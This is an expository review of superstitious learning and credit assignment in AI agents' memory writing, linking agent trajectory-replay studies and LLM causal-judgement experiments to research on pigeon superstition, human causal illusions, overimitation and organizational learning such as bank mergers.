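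Those figures come from an earlier set of replays with only three continuations per action, and noise in the replays lowers such correlations. The judge's median correlation rose to 0.775 against the 16-continuation replays, but it could be calculated for only 13 runs, and the interval ran from 0 to 0.775. Zhang also warns that a judge's scores can match the replays because both vary with the type of action or the stage of the run. It is therefore still uncertain how well a model can find the influential steps by reading, even for this one game.

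### Finding a better action and finding the mistake

Another part of Zhang's study tried to rescue 30 failed runs, which is closer to what designers want from failures. The study used a score to select one of the four turns for intervention. It then used one set of replays to find the alternative action that succeeded most often at that turn, and a second set to measure how well that alternative did.

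At the turn where the agent was least confident, trying a new action raised the success rate by 8.54 percentage points (interval 0.6 to 20.6) over rerunning the original action. Choosing the turn by the hindsight score gave the same gain, but the two scores picked the same turn in 23 of the 30 failures, so the second result adds little independent confirmation.

Choosing the turn at random and then picking the best alternative in the same way did almost as well as using the scores to choose the turn. The scores were ahead by 3.33 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3, so it is unclear whether they helped at all. The evidence supports the claim that the procedure found better actions, but it does not establish that the scores located where the run went wrong.

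Zhang also measured the effects of the hindsight information and the replay counts separately. Giving the scoring model the run's outcome did not measurably raise the rescue rate. Choosing the alternative by its replay record, instead of taking the first on the list, raised it by 7.5 points. But in a fresh test on the same failures, with 1,324 turns to choose from, using the replay record added only 0.83 points, with an interval that included zero.

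These results come from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in one simulated environment, with four alternatives sampled per turn. Stronger agents make different mistakes, and when a turn allows hundreds of actions, four samples may miss a better one.

A second replay study suggests that a trajectory contains some usable evidence about how much each step mattered. In *GraphOPD*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) use fixed rules to link two steps when the later action mentions something the earlier one changed. For example, they link picking up a knife to cleaning it. They score each step by its place in this network of dependencies. In 30 ALFWorld runs, with ten steps replayed in each, the score had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the steps' effects, compared with 0.34 for a score based on how far the model had drifted from its earlier version.

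Lin and colleagues treat their replays as ground truth and do not repeat them to check whether the ranking holds. Random noise in the replays would usually make the true relationship look weaker, so their finding that dependencies carry information is still plausible. In the login example, such rules would not strongly link the cache to the login, because the login command does not mention the cache. This would be true even on a platform where expired cache data did block logins.

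### Removing steps from successful runs

Another test is to delete a step and see whether the rest still works. In *TrajEvolve*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this with successful runs to train agents that waste fewer steps. They remove one step, along with any later actions that are impossible without it, and replay the remaining actions exactly as recorded. They label the step redundant if the task still succeeds and necessary if it doesn't.

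In one ALFWorld run, the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table. It went to a drawer and opened it, did the same at a second drawer, and found no knife in either. It then found a knife on a countertop, took it to a sink, cleaned it and put it on the side table. The removal test labelled the first four steps redundant and the other six necessary. All ten actions were valid, and the outcome label gave them equal credit.

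The redundant steps were reasonable when the agent took them, because it did not yet know where the knife was. A lesson built from only the six necessary steps would send the next agent straight to the countertop, which works only if the knife is there again. Removing superstitious steps in this way can produce a procedure that generalizes badly. Wen and colleagues partly guard against this by keeping every step that only gathers information, such as examining an object. Replaying fixed actions cannot test those steps, because the later actions stay the same whatever the agent learned.

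If a task fails after a step is removed, that is weaker evidence that the step was necessary than a success would be that it was unnecessary. Wen and colleagues describe an agent that opens a cabinet, walks to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. Deleting only the return makes the task fail, even though the agent never needed to leave the cabinet.

The test also needs an environment that responds the same way each time. On the platform where 70% of logins work, a replay without the cache step would fail 30% of the time by chance, and the useless step would then appear necessary.

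None of this works on a failed run, because the task fails with or without the step. Wen and colleagues therefore train a small model on the labels from successful runs and use it to judge failed ones. On successful ALFWorld runs, the model agreed with the removal test 95% of the time. On failed runs, they could only compare it with another language model, GPT-5.2, and the two agreed 85% of the time. They call the second figure an approximate reference because GPT-5.2 may be wrong.

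The obstacle is that steps are judged by whether the whole run reached its goal, but a fragment could in principle have its own test. A researcher could delete the cache step from the failed deployment, replay the login many times, and count how often the agent reached the logged-in page. Wen and colleagues did not try this, and their labels do not identify which parts of a failed run achieved something worth keeping.

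### Judges that read the record

When a run can't be replayed, several training methods rely on a language model's reading of it. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes a judge that sorts each step into one of four roles: decisive progress, useful exploration, harmless activity without progress, and regression. Regression includes pointless repetition as well as damage. The judge sees up to five steps before and after the one it is sorting and is not told whether the run succeeded.

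Two people labelled 135 steps from nine successful and nine failed runs, and a third settled their disagreements. The successful runs contained a good deal of waste. In one ALFWorld run, the agent examined the same fridge 15 times in a row before it found an apple elsewhere and finished the task. A judge model that reasoned before answering found regressions inside successful runs with an F1 score of 86, where 100 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Without that reasoning, the same model scored 29. Reading the record of a run can therefore catch some useless steps, particularly repetitions that visibly change nothing.

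Memory writers that look for successes inside failed runs need the opposite skill. The audit could not measure it because the human labellers found no decisive progress in the nine failed runs. The closest available figure is the reasoning judge's score of 65 for recognising decisive progress in successful runs. The judge scored 95 for recognising useful exploration in failed runs, based on 21 examples, but discovering where something is differs from completing part of the task. Nine runs are too few to show that decisive progress is rare in failures. The labels also come from people reading the runs, and *TRIAGE* acknowledges that proving a step necessary would require interventions in the environment.

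In *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent diagnoses its own errors after each run. It must name the type of error and the step where it occurred, and support the claim with an exact quotation from that step. FAULT discards diagnoses whose quotations do not match, estimates from many runs how strongly each type of error is associated with failure, and penalises the steps accordingly. In 300 failed runs, a separate language model, which did not see the penalties, chose the earliest step whose correction would most likely have saved the run. FAULT's most heavily penalised step matched that choice in 82 runs (27%). GiGPO, a method that compares actions taken from the same state in different runs, matched it in 21 runs.

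That is a clear improvement, but the two readers still disagreed on the exact step in nearly three quarters of the failures. Even agreement would not have shown that a step caused the failure, since nobody replayed the judge's chosen steps with a correction. The quotation check confirms that an event happened, but not what it caused. Before reinforcement learning, the agent's diagnosis of the main error fell within two steps of the reference answer 48% of the time, below the 60% threshold that Zhu and colleagues had set.

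Both methods nevertheless trained better agents. FAULT reached 91.0% success on ALFWorld, compared with 80.6% for GiGPO from the same starting model. The judge in *TRIAGE* raised one agent's success rate there from 79.6% to 87.5%, although a version of the judge that did not reason first lowered it to 76.8%. Credit that is often wrong about individual steps can still improve an agent if it is right on average, but a lesson written from one run is not averaged with others.

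### What a memory writer can learn by reading

A memory writer can often infer from a trajectory that the agent reached an intermediate result. For example, a page that greets the user by name is good evidence of a successful login. The memory writer can also rule out some steps as causes of that result, such as a command that returned an error or the fifteenth check of the same fridge.

The writer has to guess what would have happened without the remaining steps. A more capable model may guess better, because it has more information about caches and passwords. The judge in Zhang's study is an older model, and a current one might score well above 0.114. But when general knowledge doesn't help, as with an unfamiliar company's internal software, even a more capable model has only the one sequence of events to go on.

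None of these studies replayed fragments that a reader had picked from failed runs to test whether their steps had produced the intermediate result. Such a test would need many repetitions. With 16 tries in each condition, the 25-point difference between success rates of 95% and 70% would have a margin of error of about 25 points.

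## Laboratory experiments on superstition in animals and people

Psychologists have used pigeons to study the mistake behind the cache lesson. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), B. F. Skinner fed hungry birds at regular intervals, regardless of what they were doing, and recorded how they behaved between feedings.

### Skinner's pigeons

Skinner kept eight pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put them in a cage for a few minutes a day. Every 15 seconds, a clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds. Six birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, a third seemed to lift an invisible bar with its head, two swung their heads like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor.

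Skinner explained the behavior as a feedback loop. A bird that happens to be doing something when food appears starts doing it more often. This makes it more likely to be doing the same thing when food next appears, which strengthens the habit. Food every 15 seconds was effective at establishing habits, but food once a minute was much less effective, because the bird did many other things in between without reward.

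An established ritual was hard to remove. After the food stopped, one bird that had learned to hop from side to side made more than 10,000 hops before it nearly quit. The hopping returned when the food did. Skinner then stopped the food until the hopping died out again. When the food returned this time, the bird developed a different habit, walking around the cage, which fits the idea that chance determines which habit forms.

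### The challenge to Skinner's explanation

*The "Superstition" Experiment* (Staddon and Simmelhag, 1971) repeated the procedure with closer observation. Four pigeons received free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, while observers recorded when each of 16 activities occurred. Once the birds had settled down, turning, wing-flapping and similar movements came mostly in the first seconds after a feeding. Food hardly ever followed those movements directly, so accidental reward could not easily explain them. All four birds eventually pecked the wall around the feeder as the next feeding approached.

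The early sessions fit Skinner's loop even less well. Three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, the act that most often coincided with food. Skinner's loop should have strengthened this act, but it disappeared abruptly and pecking replaced it. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that because pigeons peck when they eat, they also come to peck when they expect food, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated. They acknowledged that this did not explain every case.

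In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) tried to set up coincidences between particular acts and food. They trained two pigeons to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then gave all four free food every 15 seconds. The trained acts were frequent at first, so they had many chances to coincide with food, but both declined. The birds instead began to move as untrained pigeons did, stepping from side to side, bobbing their heads and bumping their breasts against the feeder wall.

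In another experiment, Timberlake and Lucas withheld food whenever a bird stayed near the feeder. All four birds still developed the wall habit, though it later declined in three. When the feeder was in the middle of the floor, two of four birds mostly circled it with their heads down, as pigeons do when they forage on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that Skinner's explanation was wrong and that regular feeding brings out food-finding behaviour that pigeons already have. They saw very little pecking, which also counts against Staddon and Simmelhag's comparison with Pavlov.

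Skinner stood by his claim in *Upon Further Reflection*, writing that he had repeated the demonstration many times in lectures and that each bird soon showed "a food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography". Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, questioned whether the later experiments were true replications, because they focused on settled behaviour after long training. But in one of Timberlake and Lucas's experiments, the common wall habit appeared within the first two sessions, so more varied behaviour early in training does not fully explain why their results differed from Skinner's.

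Skinner was right that animals develop useless routines when food arrives regardless of what they do, and these routines can last a long time. Timberlake and Lucas found that rewards could modify the routines somewhat. But the evidence for Skinner's explanation, that a chance pairing of behavior and food decides which routine appears, is weak.

The same doubt applies to an agent that clears its cache. Online troubleshooting guides often recommend clearing the cache, so a language model may do it without any lesson from an earlier run, and deleting the lesson would then change little. An operator can check this by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the lesson.

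### People who receive free rewards

People sometimes repeat useless acts too. Catania and Cutts (1963), in *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, gave people two buttons. Pressing one earned a reward about every 30 seconds on average, but people also pressed the other, which never earned a reward. A useless press could easily come just before a rewarded one, as the cache step came just before the login.

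In 1987, Ono put 20 students in front of three levers and delivered rewards every 30 or 60 seconds, at fixed or varying intervals, whether or not the students touched anything. Only three students developed consistent superstitious behaviour, according to *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, a review of such experiments. According to the same review, activity can increase during free rewards for reasons other than accidental reward, and several studies relied on what people said about causes instead of what they did. Coincidence therefore seems to produce lasting rituals in only a few people, at least in a short session with levers.

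### Judging whether a useless action works

False beliefs about causes are much easier to produce. In the standard experiment, a volunteer plays a doctor and sees the records of a few dozen invented patients, one at a time. Each record shows whether the patient took a drug and whether the patient recovered. By design, patients recover equally often with and without the drug. The volunteer then rates the drug from 0 (ineffective) to 100 (totally effective).

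The correct answer depends on all four combinations of drug and recovery. An invented set of 100 patients could look like this:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | a = 56 | b = 24 |
| Did not take the drug | c = 14 | d = 6 |

Psychologists write the contingency as ΔP, which here compares the recovery rates in the two rows:

ΔP = a / (a + b) − c / (c + d) = 56/80 − 14/20 = 0.7 − 0.7 = 0

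The drug does nothing, although more than half of the patients took it and got better. *Illusions of Causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) describes the mistaken inference as "I take the pill. I happen to feel better. Therefore, it works." This inference uses only cell a, the patients who took the drug and got better.

Anything that fills cell a tends to strengthen the illusion, and frequent good results do this. *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* describes a classic experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson in which people had 40 chances to press a button or leave it alone, and then judged how much control they had over a green light. Even when the button had no effect, people claimed more control if the light came on often. *Causal illusions in the classroom* reports that this effect also appears when people see one case a day for 24 days,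 so it does not depend on seeing examples in rapid succession.

Frequent action has a similar effect. If half of the 100 patients had taken the drug, cell a would contain 35 people instead of 56, and the contingency would still be zero. When volunteers decide who gets the drug, they tend to give it to most patients. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* tested a lesson for high school students and suggests that such teaching may work largely by getting people to withhold the drug about half the time. An agent that follows the cache lesson on every login has no cases to put in the bottom row of the table, which is for cases where the action wasn't taken.

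Frequent good results seem to affect people's willingness to call something a cause more than their ability to recognise one. In the experiments in *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*, people called more relationships causal when the outcome was common, but were no worse at telling real causes from useless ones. They also reported more causes when they earned more points for correctly finding a cause than for correctly finding none. Instructing a memory writer to extract lessons from a run may similarly make it report more causes, because it is asked for findings and gets little credit for reporting that the run supports no lesson.

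The size of the illusion is less certain than its existence. On a scale from 0 to 100, the right answer for a useless drug is 0, so every error raises the average, as *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* points out. A scale that also allows "harmful" ratings lets errors in the two directions cancel out.

People can also keep a belief after seeing the relevant cases. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) discusses the idea that they attribute the recoveries in cell c to some other, hidden cause and so keep crediting the drug for those in cell a. In the login example, someone might explain a success without a cleared cache by saying the platform was quiet that day.

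### Children who copy useless steps

Experiments on imitation are also relevant, because an agent that reads a lesson is following somebody else's procedure, while pigeons and volunteers learn from their own observations. In *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching in Chimpanzees and Children*, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- to four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first pushed a stick into a hole in the top, which achieved nothing, and then used it through a hole in the front to reach the reward.

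When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied both steps. When it was transparent, they could see that the first step had no effect, and they mostly left it out. The children copied the first step either way, a tendency psychologists call overimitation.

Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil (2007), in *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation*, tested whether children copy an adult's unnecessary actions just to be polite, even though they know the actions are unnecessary. They first trained three- to five-year-olds to point out unnecessary actions. The children still copied such actions on new objects, even after an adult had told them to do only what was needed. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children who watch an adult deliberately act on an object automatically take the action to be part of how the object works. The children copied less when the unnecessary action involved a part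 that did not touch the rest of the object.

Another explanation is that children take the demonstration as a rule about how people do things. In *Over-Imitating Preschoolers Believe Unnecessary Actions Are Normative*, Ben Kenward (2012) had children watch a demonstration with a puppet. When the puppet left out the unnecessary step, most children protested, some by saying what one ought to do. Copying can also be reasonable when a step takes little time or effort and the adult usually knows more. These explanations can all be partly true, since a child may believe both that a step works and that leaving it out is wrong.

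The best way to repair an agent depends on why it clears the cache. Evidence about success rates may change its behaviour if it expects the step to help, but a reminder that stored lessons are optional may work better if it clears the cache because the step is in its prompt.

### The same judgements by language models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave the drug task to three models. They wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, all with zero contingency, and asked for a rating from 0 to 100 without any explanation. They averaged ten answers per list:

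| Model | Mean rating | Share of answers that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Ratings were no lower for invented drugs and diseases than for real ones, such as paracetamol for fever, and if anything were slightly higher. Prior knowledge could explain high ratings only for the real treatments. The models were no more cautious when they lacked background knowledge, which is a bad sign for memory writers that work with unfamiliar software.

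Several features of the design probably raised the ratings. The scale had no option for "harmful", and its midpoint meant "quite effective". The models could not write out a count before answering. The printed sample list also starts with 13 consecutive patients who took the medicine and recovered, and Carro and colleagues suggest that the order of cases could matter. They tested no people, so the results cannot show whether the models were worse than human volunteers. All three models are now old, and a current model that can reason before it answers would probably count the four cells correctly.

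Even a memory writer that counts correctly can misjudge contingency if it has seen only one run. In the login example, the agent's one attempt without clearing the cache failed, and its one attempt after clearing it worked. The formula gives 1/1 − 0/1 = 1, the highest possible contingency, although the true contingency between clearing the cache and logging in is zero.

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with 100 people on each of three other tasks. In one, the larger of two companies had 16 good and 8 bad reports, and the smaller had 8 good and 4 bad. People chose to invest in the smaller company 40% of the time, and the models did so 31% of the time on average. In a similar task about choosing a teammate from one of two animal communities, people chose from the community with fewer descriptions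 46% of the time and the models 15%. Asking the models to reason step by step narrowed but did not close the gap between models and people.

Mai and colleagues count any preference for the larger group as an illusion because the proportions are equal. This is debatable, because somebody who starts with no opinion about either company would estimate its rate of good news at 65.4% from 16 reports in 24 and at 64.3% from 8 in 12, which makes the company with more reports a slightly better choice. In a further test with four of the models, Mai and colleagues gave the larger group a slightly worse record, and the models still favoured it significantly in seven of eight comparisons. This only partly answers the objection, because the records differed by only about three percentage points.

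The third task, which is closer to reading a trajectory, described pairs of events that might or might not be connected, such as a surge in emails before a decision about a promotion. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 for "uncertain", people's ratings averaged 4.3 and the models' averaged 5.4. When Mai and colleagues changed the order of events so that it was evidence against a connection, the four models they tested gave ratings of about 2.6. So the models used the order of events as evidence, which is sensible but does not help with the cache lesson, where the useless step did come first.

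Models do better when they start with the right causal structure. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) tested more than 20 models on 11 judgements about two possible causes of one effect. Most of the models followed the rules of causal reasoning more strictly than people did. This suggests that models are weaker at inferring causes from poor evidence than at reasoning about known causes.

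Being able to experiment also helps, though models don't always use the opportunity well. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), people and models chose which objects to test to find out which ones set off a detector. Some leading models came close to human accuracy but often chose less informative tests. A memory writer normally can't choose tests, because it reads the run after it has ended.

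### Lessons written from good and bad luck

Nakayashiki's two-tool experiment tested lesson-writing itself with 11 models from 2026. For each of 256 invented tasks, a log of at least 180 runs per tool showed that one tool was clearly more reliable. The models followed the instructions of Ouyang and colleagues to write lessons from chance successes and failures of both tools. A new session then read a lesson, along with the log, and chose the next tool.

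After a chance failure of the better tool, the new sessions chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when they had the lesson, compared with 0.4% when they had an irrelevant note. After a lucky success of the worse tool, the figures were 0.4% and 0.3%. Lessons from bad luck therefore affected the models' later choices much more than lessons from good luck. This is somewhat reassuring about superstitious procedures, which start from lucky successes, but the models had a strong reason in the log to reject the worse tool, and the logs that agents keep of their own runs rarely include success rates for every alternative.

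Some of the switching after a failure may have been reasonable, because a recent error can mean that a tool has broken. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, compared with 18 when it did not. Telling the writer to judge the decision by the information the agent had at the time reduced the rate of worse choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction for successes and failures, with an explicit option to say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%.

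The models varied widely around the average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases after reading a lesson from a chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Obedience doesn't fully explain the effect, because Kimi K3 followed its own lesson to the worse tool in 12.5% of cases, even though it ignored a bare instruction to use that tool all 1,024 times it was tested.

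In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". It could work that out because the trajectory included the tool's record over hundreds of runs. The trajectory in the login example has no such record.

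## Superstitious learning in organizations

Managers often have as little evidence as a memory writer that has read a single run. A bank may buy only a few other banks in a decade, no two purchases are alike, and the results can take years to appear. Its managers still draw lessons from each purchase and write them into manuals and checklists. Since at least the 1980s, organizational researchers have studied how such lessons go wrong, and they took the word "superstitious" from psychology.

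### Success that does not depend on the routine

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes organizations as collections of routines, including rule books, technologies and unwritten conventions. An organization learns when its members turn conclusions about the past into routines. People who join later receive the lesson without the history behind it, much as an agent finds "clear the cache before logging in" in its prompt without the run it came from.

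Levitt and March say superstitious learning occurs when "the subjective experience of learning is compelling" but people have misunderstood how actions and outcomes are connected. They trace many cases to judgements of success that hardly depend on what the organization did. In a boom, or when targets are low, almost any routine counts as a success. People credit the routine they happened to be using, repeat it and stop trying others, so arbitrary early choices largely decide which routine they end up with. In a slump, or when targets are out of reach, everything fails, so people keep replacing their routines, including good ones.

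Targets based on recent performance cause a similar problem. Suppose a firm's sales vary at random around a constant level, and the firm counts a quarter as a success if sales beat the previous quarter's. About half of all quarters will then be successes, whatever the firm does. A manager who changes one thing every quarter will soon have a list of changes that seemed to work.

An agent's memory can have the same fault. If the developer counts any valid response from a tool as a local success, most sequences of steps will qualify, and the memory writer will mainly record what the agent happened to do.

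Levitt and March distinguish superstition from a competency trap. Staff get better at the software they use most, so an inferior program may actually give them better results than a superior one they have never practised with. They correctly judge that the familiar program works better for them now, but they underestimate what they could achieve after learning the new one. An agent with fixed weights doesn't gain skill through practice, but its memory may accumulate more advice about a familiar tool than about a better one.

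People also keep mistaken beliefs that serve their interests. Leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or circumstances. Supporters of a policy often take its failure as a sign that nobody pursued it hard enough.

### Learning from one event or none

Even unbiased people would struggle to learn from ordinary experience, because it is a badly designed experiment. Levitt and March point out that an organization sees few events, given how complicated and changeable its surroundings are. Success also leads people to stop experimenting, just as agents with the cache lesson never log in without clearing the cache. Competitors are also learning, so the same routine can give different results from one year to the next.

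In *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (1991), March, Sproull and Tamuz examine how organizations interpret rare events and how they balance agreeing on an interpretation with getting it right. These two goals can conflict. After a failed product launch, for example, a team has to settle on an explanation before it can plan the next launch, and agreeing on one may make it seem more certain than it is. March and colleagues call the general problem "learning from fragments of history". They do not claim that the methods they observed reliably produce valid knowledge or better performance.

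People can learn from events that almost happened. An airline that has never had a collision can study the flights that came close to one. Levitt and March discuss using such hypothetical histories to supplement a short record. These histories give people more material and provoke less argument about blame, but they are partly invented and add their own errors. A memory writer also relies on a hypothetical history whenever it assumes that a login would have failed if the agent had not cleared the cache.

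Organizations can also pool their experience, but this enlarges the sample less than it seems to, because their experiences are often not independent. Levitt and March warn that part of what a firm learns from others is probably "an echo of its own previous knowledge". A thousand agents that share one memory would have this problem in an extreme form, because they would all follow the same lessons.

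Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, argue that learning itself distorts the record of successes and failures. As people improve at a task and stick to what they are good at, they see fewer failures. They may then be just as confident in areas where they have less skill.

Promotion adds to the distortion, because firms promote people who have succeeded, some of whom were lucky. Suppose 1,000 equally able managers each run five projects with a 50% chance of success. About 31 managers will succeed all five times. If the firm promotes those 31, its senior staff will all have perfect records, but about half of their next projects will fail. An agent memory that keeps only successful runs selects its lessons in the same way.

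### Confidence and results in bank mergers

Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, tried to measure superstition inside companies by studying mergers among American banks. Zollo argues that managers often can't tell whether a merger succeeded, let alone why, because the acquired bank no longer has its own accounts once it has been absorbed. Managers may then treat the number of mergers they have handled as a measure of their skill. Zollo calls this a confidence trap, in which experience raises people's confidence faster than their understanding of what leads to success.

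In 1996, Zollo surveyed the 250 largest bank holding companies in the United States. Of the 164 that had made acquisitions since 1985 and had not themselves been bought, 51 replied. The final analysis covered 167 acquisitions by 29 banks, each of which had made at least five. It used these measures:

- **Result:** the return on the acquiring bank's shares over the next 36 months, minus the return on shares in companies of similar size and similar market value relative to book value.
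- **Belief in past success:** the share of the bank's earlier acquisitions that its own manager rated "OK" or "great", as opposed to average or problematic.
- **Experience:** the number of earlier acquisitions.
- **Written knowledge:** the number of manuals, checklists, planning models and similar tools that the bank had developed by then.
- **Variety:** how much the banks it had bought earlier differed in profitability before the purchase.

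Banks whose managers rated more of their earlier acquisitions as successes had worse results. When the proportion rated as successes was one standard deviation higher (roughly 38 percentage points), the bank's shares did 21 points worse over the following three years (standard error 5). This estimate controls for the size of both banks, the quality of the target, the overlap between their territories and the degree of integration. The number of earlier acquisitions on its own had no clear relationship with results.

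Zollo then let the effect of belief depend on the other three measures. The estimates give

change in return = −0.14 − 0.18E + 0.19W + 0.14V

for each additional standard deviation of belief in past success. E, W and V are the bank's experience, written knowledge and variety, in standard deviations above or below average. The standard errors of the four numbers are 0.05, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.06. Some combinations look like this:

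| Bank | Change in three-year return per standard deviation of belief |
|---|---|
| Average on all three measures | −14 points |
| More experience (E = 1) | −32 points |
| More experience and more written knowledge (E = 1, W = 1) | −13 points |
| More variety (V = 1) | 0 points |
| More written knowledge (W = 1) | +5 points |

A bank one standard deviation above average in experience had made about 21 earlier acquisitions, compared with an average of 11. The published version, *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* (Zollo, 2009), reports the same pattern and argues that the problem is especially relevant to rare and complex decisions.

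Zollo illustrates overconfidence with an example from Gabriel Szulanski. Banc One had a lot of experience moving the banks it bought onto its own computer systems. When it bought a Colorado bank that was halfway through a change of systems, it tried to complete that change and its own conversion at the same time, and a long period of instability followed. In the terms used for agents, this looks more like a misgeneralized procedure than a superstitious one, because the conversion routine had worked elsewhere.

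The chip maker Intel took the opposite attitude. Its managers were not sure what made their factories so productive, so they copied existing ones exactly, down to the colour of the walls. Some of those details surely had no effect, but testing each one could have cost more than copying it, and leaving out one that mattered could have been very expensive. An operator might reasonably keep a doubtful step in an agent's memory for the same reason, if the step is quick and safe. But Intel's managers knew they were unsure which details mattered, whereas a lesson such as "clear the cache before logging in" includes no warning that the step may be unnecessary.

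### Other explanations for the merger results

The managers' ratings barely correlated with the share returns that followed the same acquisitions (0.06). Zollo treats this as a sign that perceptions had diverged from performance. It could also mean that share returns are a poor measure of a merger, because they reflect everything the bank does and a small purchase may hardly affect them. The agents that Ouyang and colleagues built grade their own runs, so their success labels resemble the managers' ratings and may have similar faults.

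The timing of the survey is a more serious problem. Zollo collected all the ratings in 1996, so the "belief in past success" before a 1990 merger is an opinion given six years later. If the 1990 merger went badly, earlier mergers may have looked better by comparison. That would produce the negative relationship even if nobody had been overconfident in 1990.

Zollo considers whether regression to the mean, the tendency of lucky performers to do less well next time, could explain the results. It would explain why banks with excellent records fell back towards the average, but not why they did worse than banks with poor records. A long record also depends less on luck than a short one, so the effect should have weakened with experience, but it grew.

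High share prices could also explain the result. If investors already admired a bank's earlier mergers, its shares were expensive from the start, and the later return could be disappointing even if the next merger went well. Comparing each bank with companies that have a similar market-to-book ratio corrects for some of this, but probably not all.

The 167 acquisitions also provide less information than 167 independent cases would. Each bank made an acquisition about every 21 months on average, so the three-year periods overlap, and one bad year for a bank's shares can count against several of its deals. The standard errors are therefore probably too small. Zollo reports that separate adjustments for the most active banks made little difference.

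Selection could bias the estimates in either direction. The banks that replied were larger than average, and any bank already ruined by overconfident mergers could not reply, which would make the problem look milder than it was. Confident banks may also have chosen harder mergers or overpaid for their targets. Overpaying would be a real effect of confidence, but it would be weak evidence of whether the bank's merger procedures worked.

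The finding about written knowledge needs careful interpretation because an agent's memory of this kind is entirely written. Banks that produce manuals may also be better run in other ways, and the measure counts tools without checking whether their advice is right. Zollo attributes the benefit largely to the work of producing the tools, in which people who handled different parts of a merger compare what they saw, examine the results and have to state what they think caused what. A memory writer that reads one run does little of this. The finding therefore supports reviewing many cases together more strongly than it supports simply writing lessons down.

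Zollo's study makes it plausible that experience can mislead experts about their own competence. It is only indirect evidence about superstitious procedures, because Zollo measured confidence and did not identify any useless practice or test whether a particular step in a merger contributed to its result.

### When it helps to value intermediate steps

A merger involves hundreds of decisions, and even a correct judgment of whether it succeeded would not show which of them to repeat. Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004) modelled this problem on a computer in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*. Their simulated organization starts with a random string of ten zeros and ones. At each step, it changes one digit or leaves the string alone, and it earns a payoff only when all ten digits are ones. It is not told that ones are better than zeros. After reaching the goal, it starts again from a new random string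 but keeps what it has learned.

The organization keeps a value for each action in each state and updates it after every step, using the same kind of rule as hindsight experience replay but for one fixed goal. If the discount γ is 0, only the payoff counts, so the organization learns only about the last step. If γ is 0.9, an action also gets credit for leading to a state from which the organization already expects to reach the goal.

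The first search took more than 1,000 steps on average. After 100 searches, organizations that assigned value to intermediate states needed about 22 steps, while those that learned only from the payoff needed about 192. Even a little knowledge shortened the search considerably, because an organization that reached a familiar state by chance could follow a known route from there. In 92% of cases, a move based on such knowledge brought the string closer to the goal.

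This supports designers who want agents to learn from useful parts of a run. But the method worked because credit spread backwards from the goal one step at a time. Denrell and colleagues also tried crediting the last 30 steps whenever the organization made progress. Search times fell quickly at first and then levelled off, and organizations that credited only one step back eventually did better. They point out that crediting 30 steps turns a mostly aimless search into a fixed habit.

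The last steps of a random search are more trustworthy than the earlier ones. The final change must have corrected the last wrong digit. The change before it must also have been a correction, because a mistake could have left exactly one digit wrong only if every digit had been right, and the search would already have ended there. The change before that may have been a mistake that spoiled a correct digit.

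In this model, every action's value starts at zero, and the organization always picks the action with the highest value. So if an action gets even a little credit for one success, the organization will repeat it the next time it is in the same state. Written lessons often have the same effect, since one lucky login can add the cache step to every later run.

Fang (2012), in *Organizational Learning as Credit Assignment*, uses the same idea to explain learning curves, the steady improvement many organizations make as they repeat a task. Fang proposes that organizations gradually recognize which intermediate states lead to the goal and so need fewer steps to reach it. Fang examined the model with simulations and experiments on people.

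Knowledge of a sequence is also fragile. When Denrell and colleagues replaced some of the simulated staff with newcomers who knew nothing, searches took longer, because a good move is of little use if whoever acts next does not know how to continue. A lesson about logging in likewise contributes to a deployment only if the agent can also do the remaining steps.

### Correct hints that make matters worse

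The advantage can vanish if the organization values an intermediate state for its own sake. Fang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems*, used a smaller puzzle with six digits and gave the simulated decision maker some hints in advance. Each hint named a correct next move for one state. After 99 practice searches, they measured how many steps the next search took:

| Number of hints | Average steps to the goal |
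|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 199.5 |
| 63 (every state except the goal) | 3.0 |

Decision makers with 1 to 23 hints did worse than those with none, although every hint was correct. The model gives the hinted move the same value as reaching the goal and never updates that value, so the decision maker learns to head for the hint.

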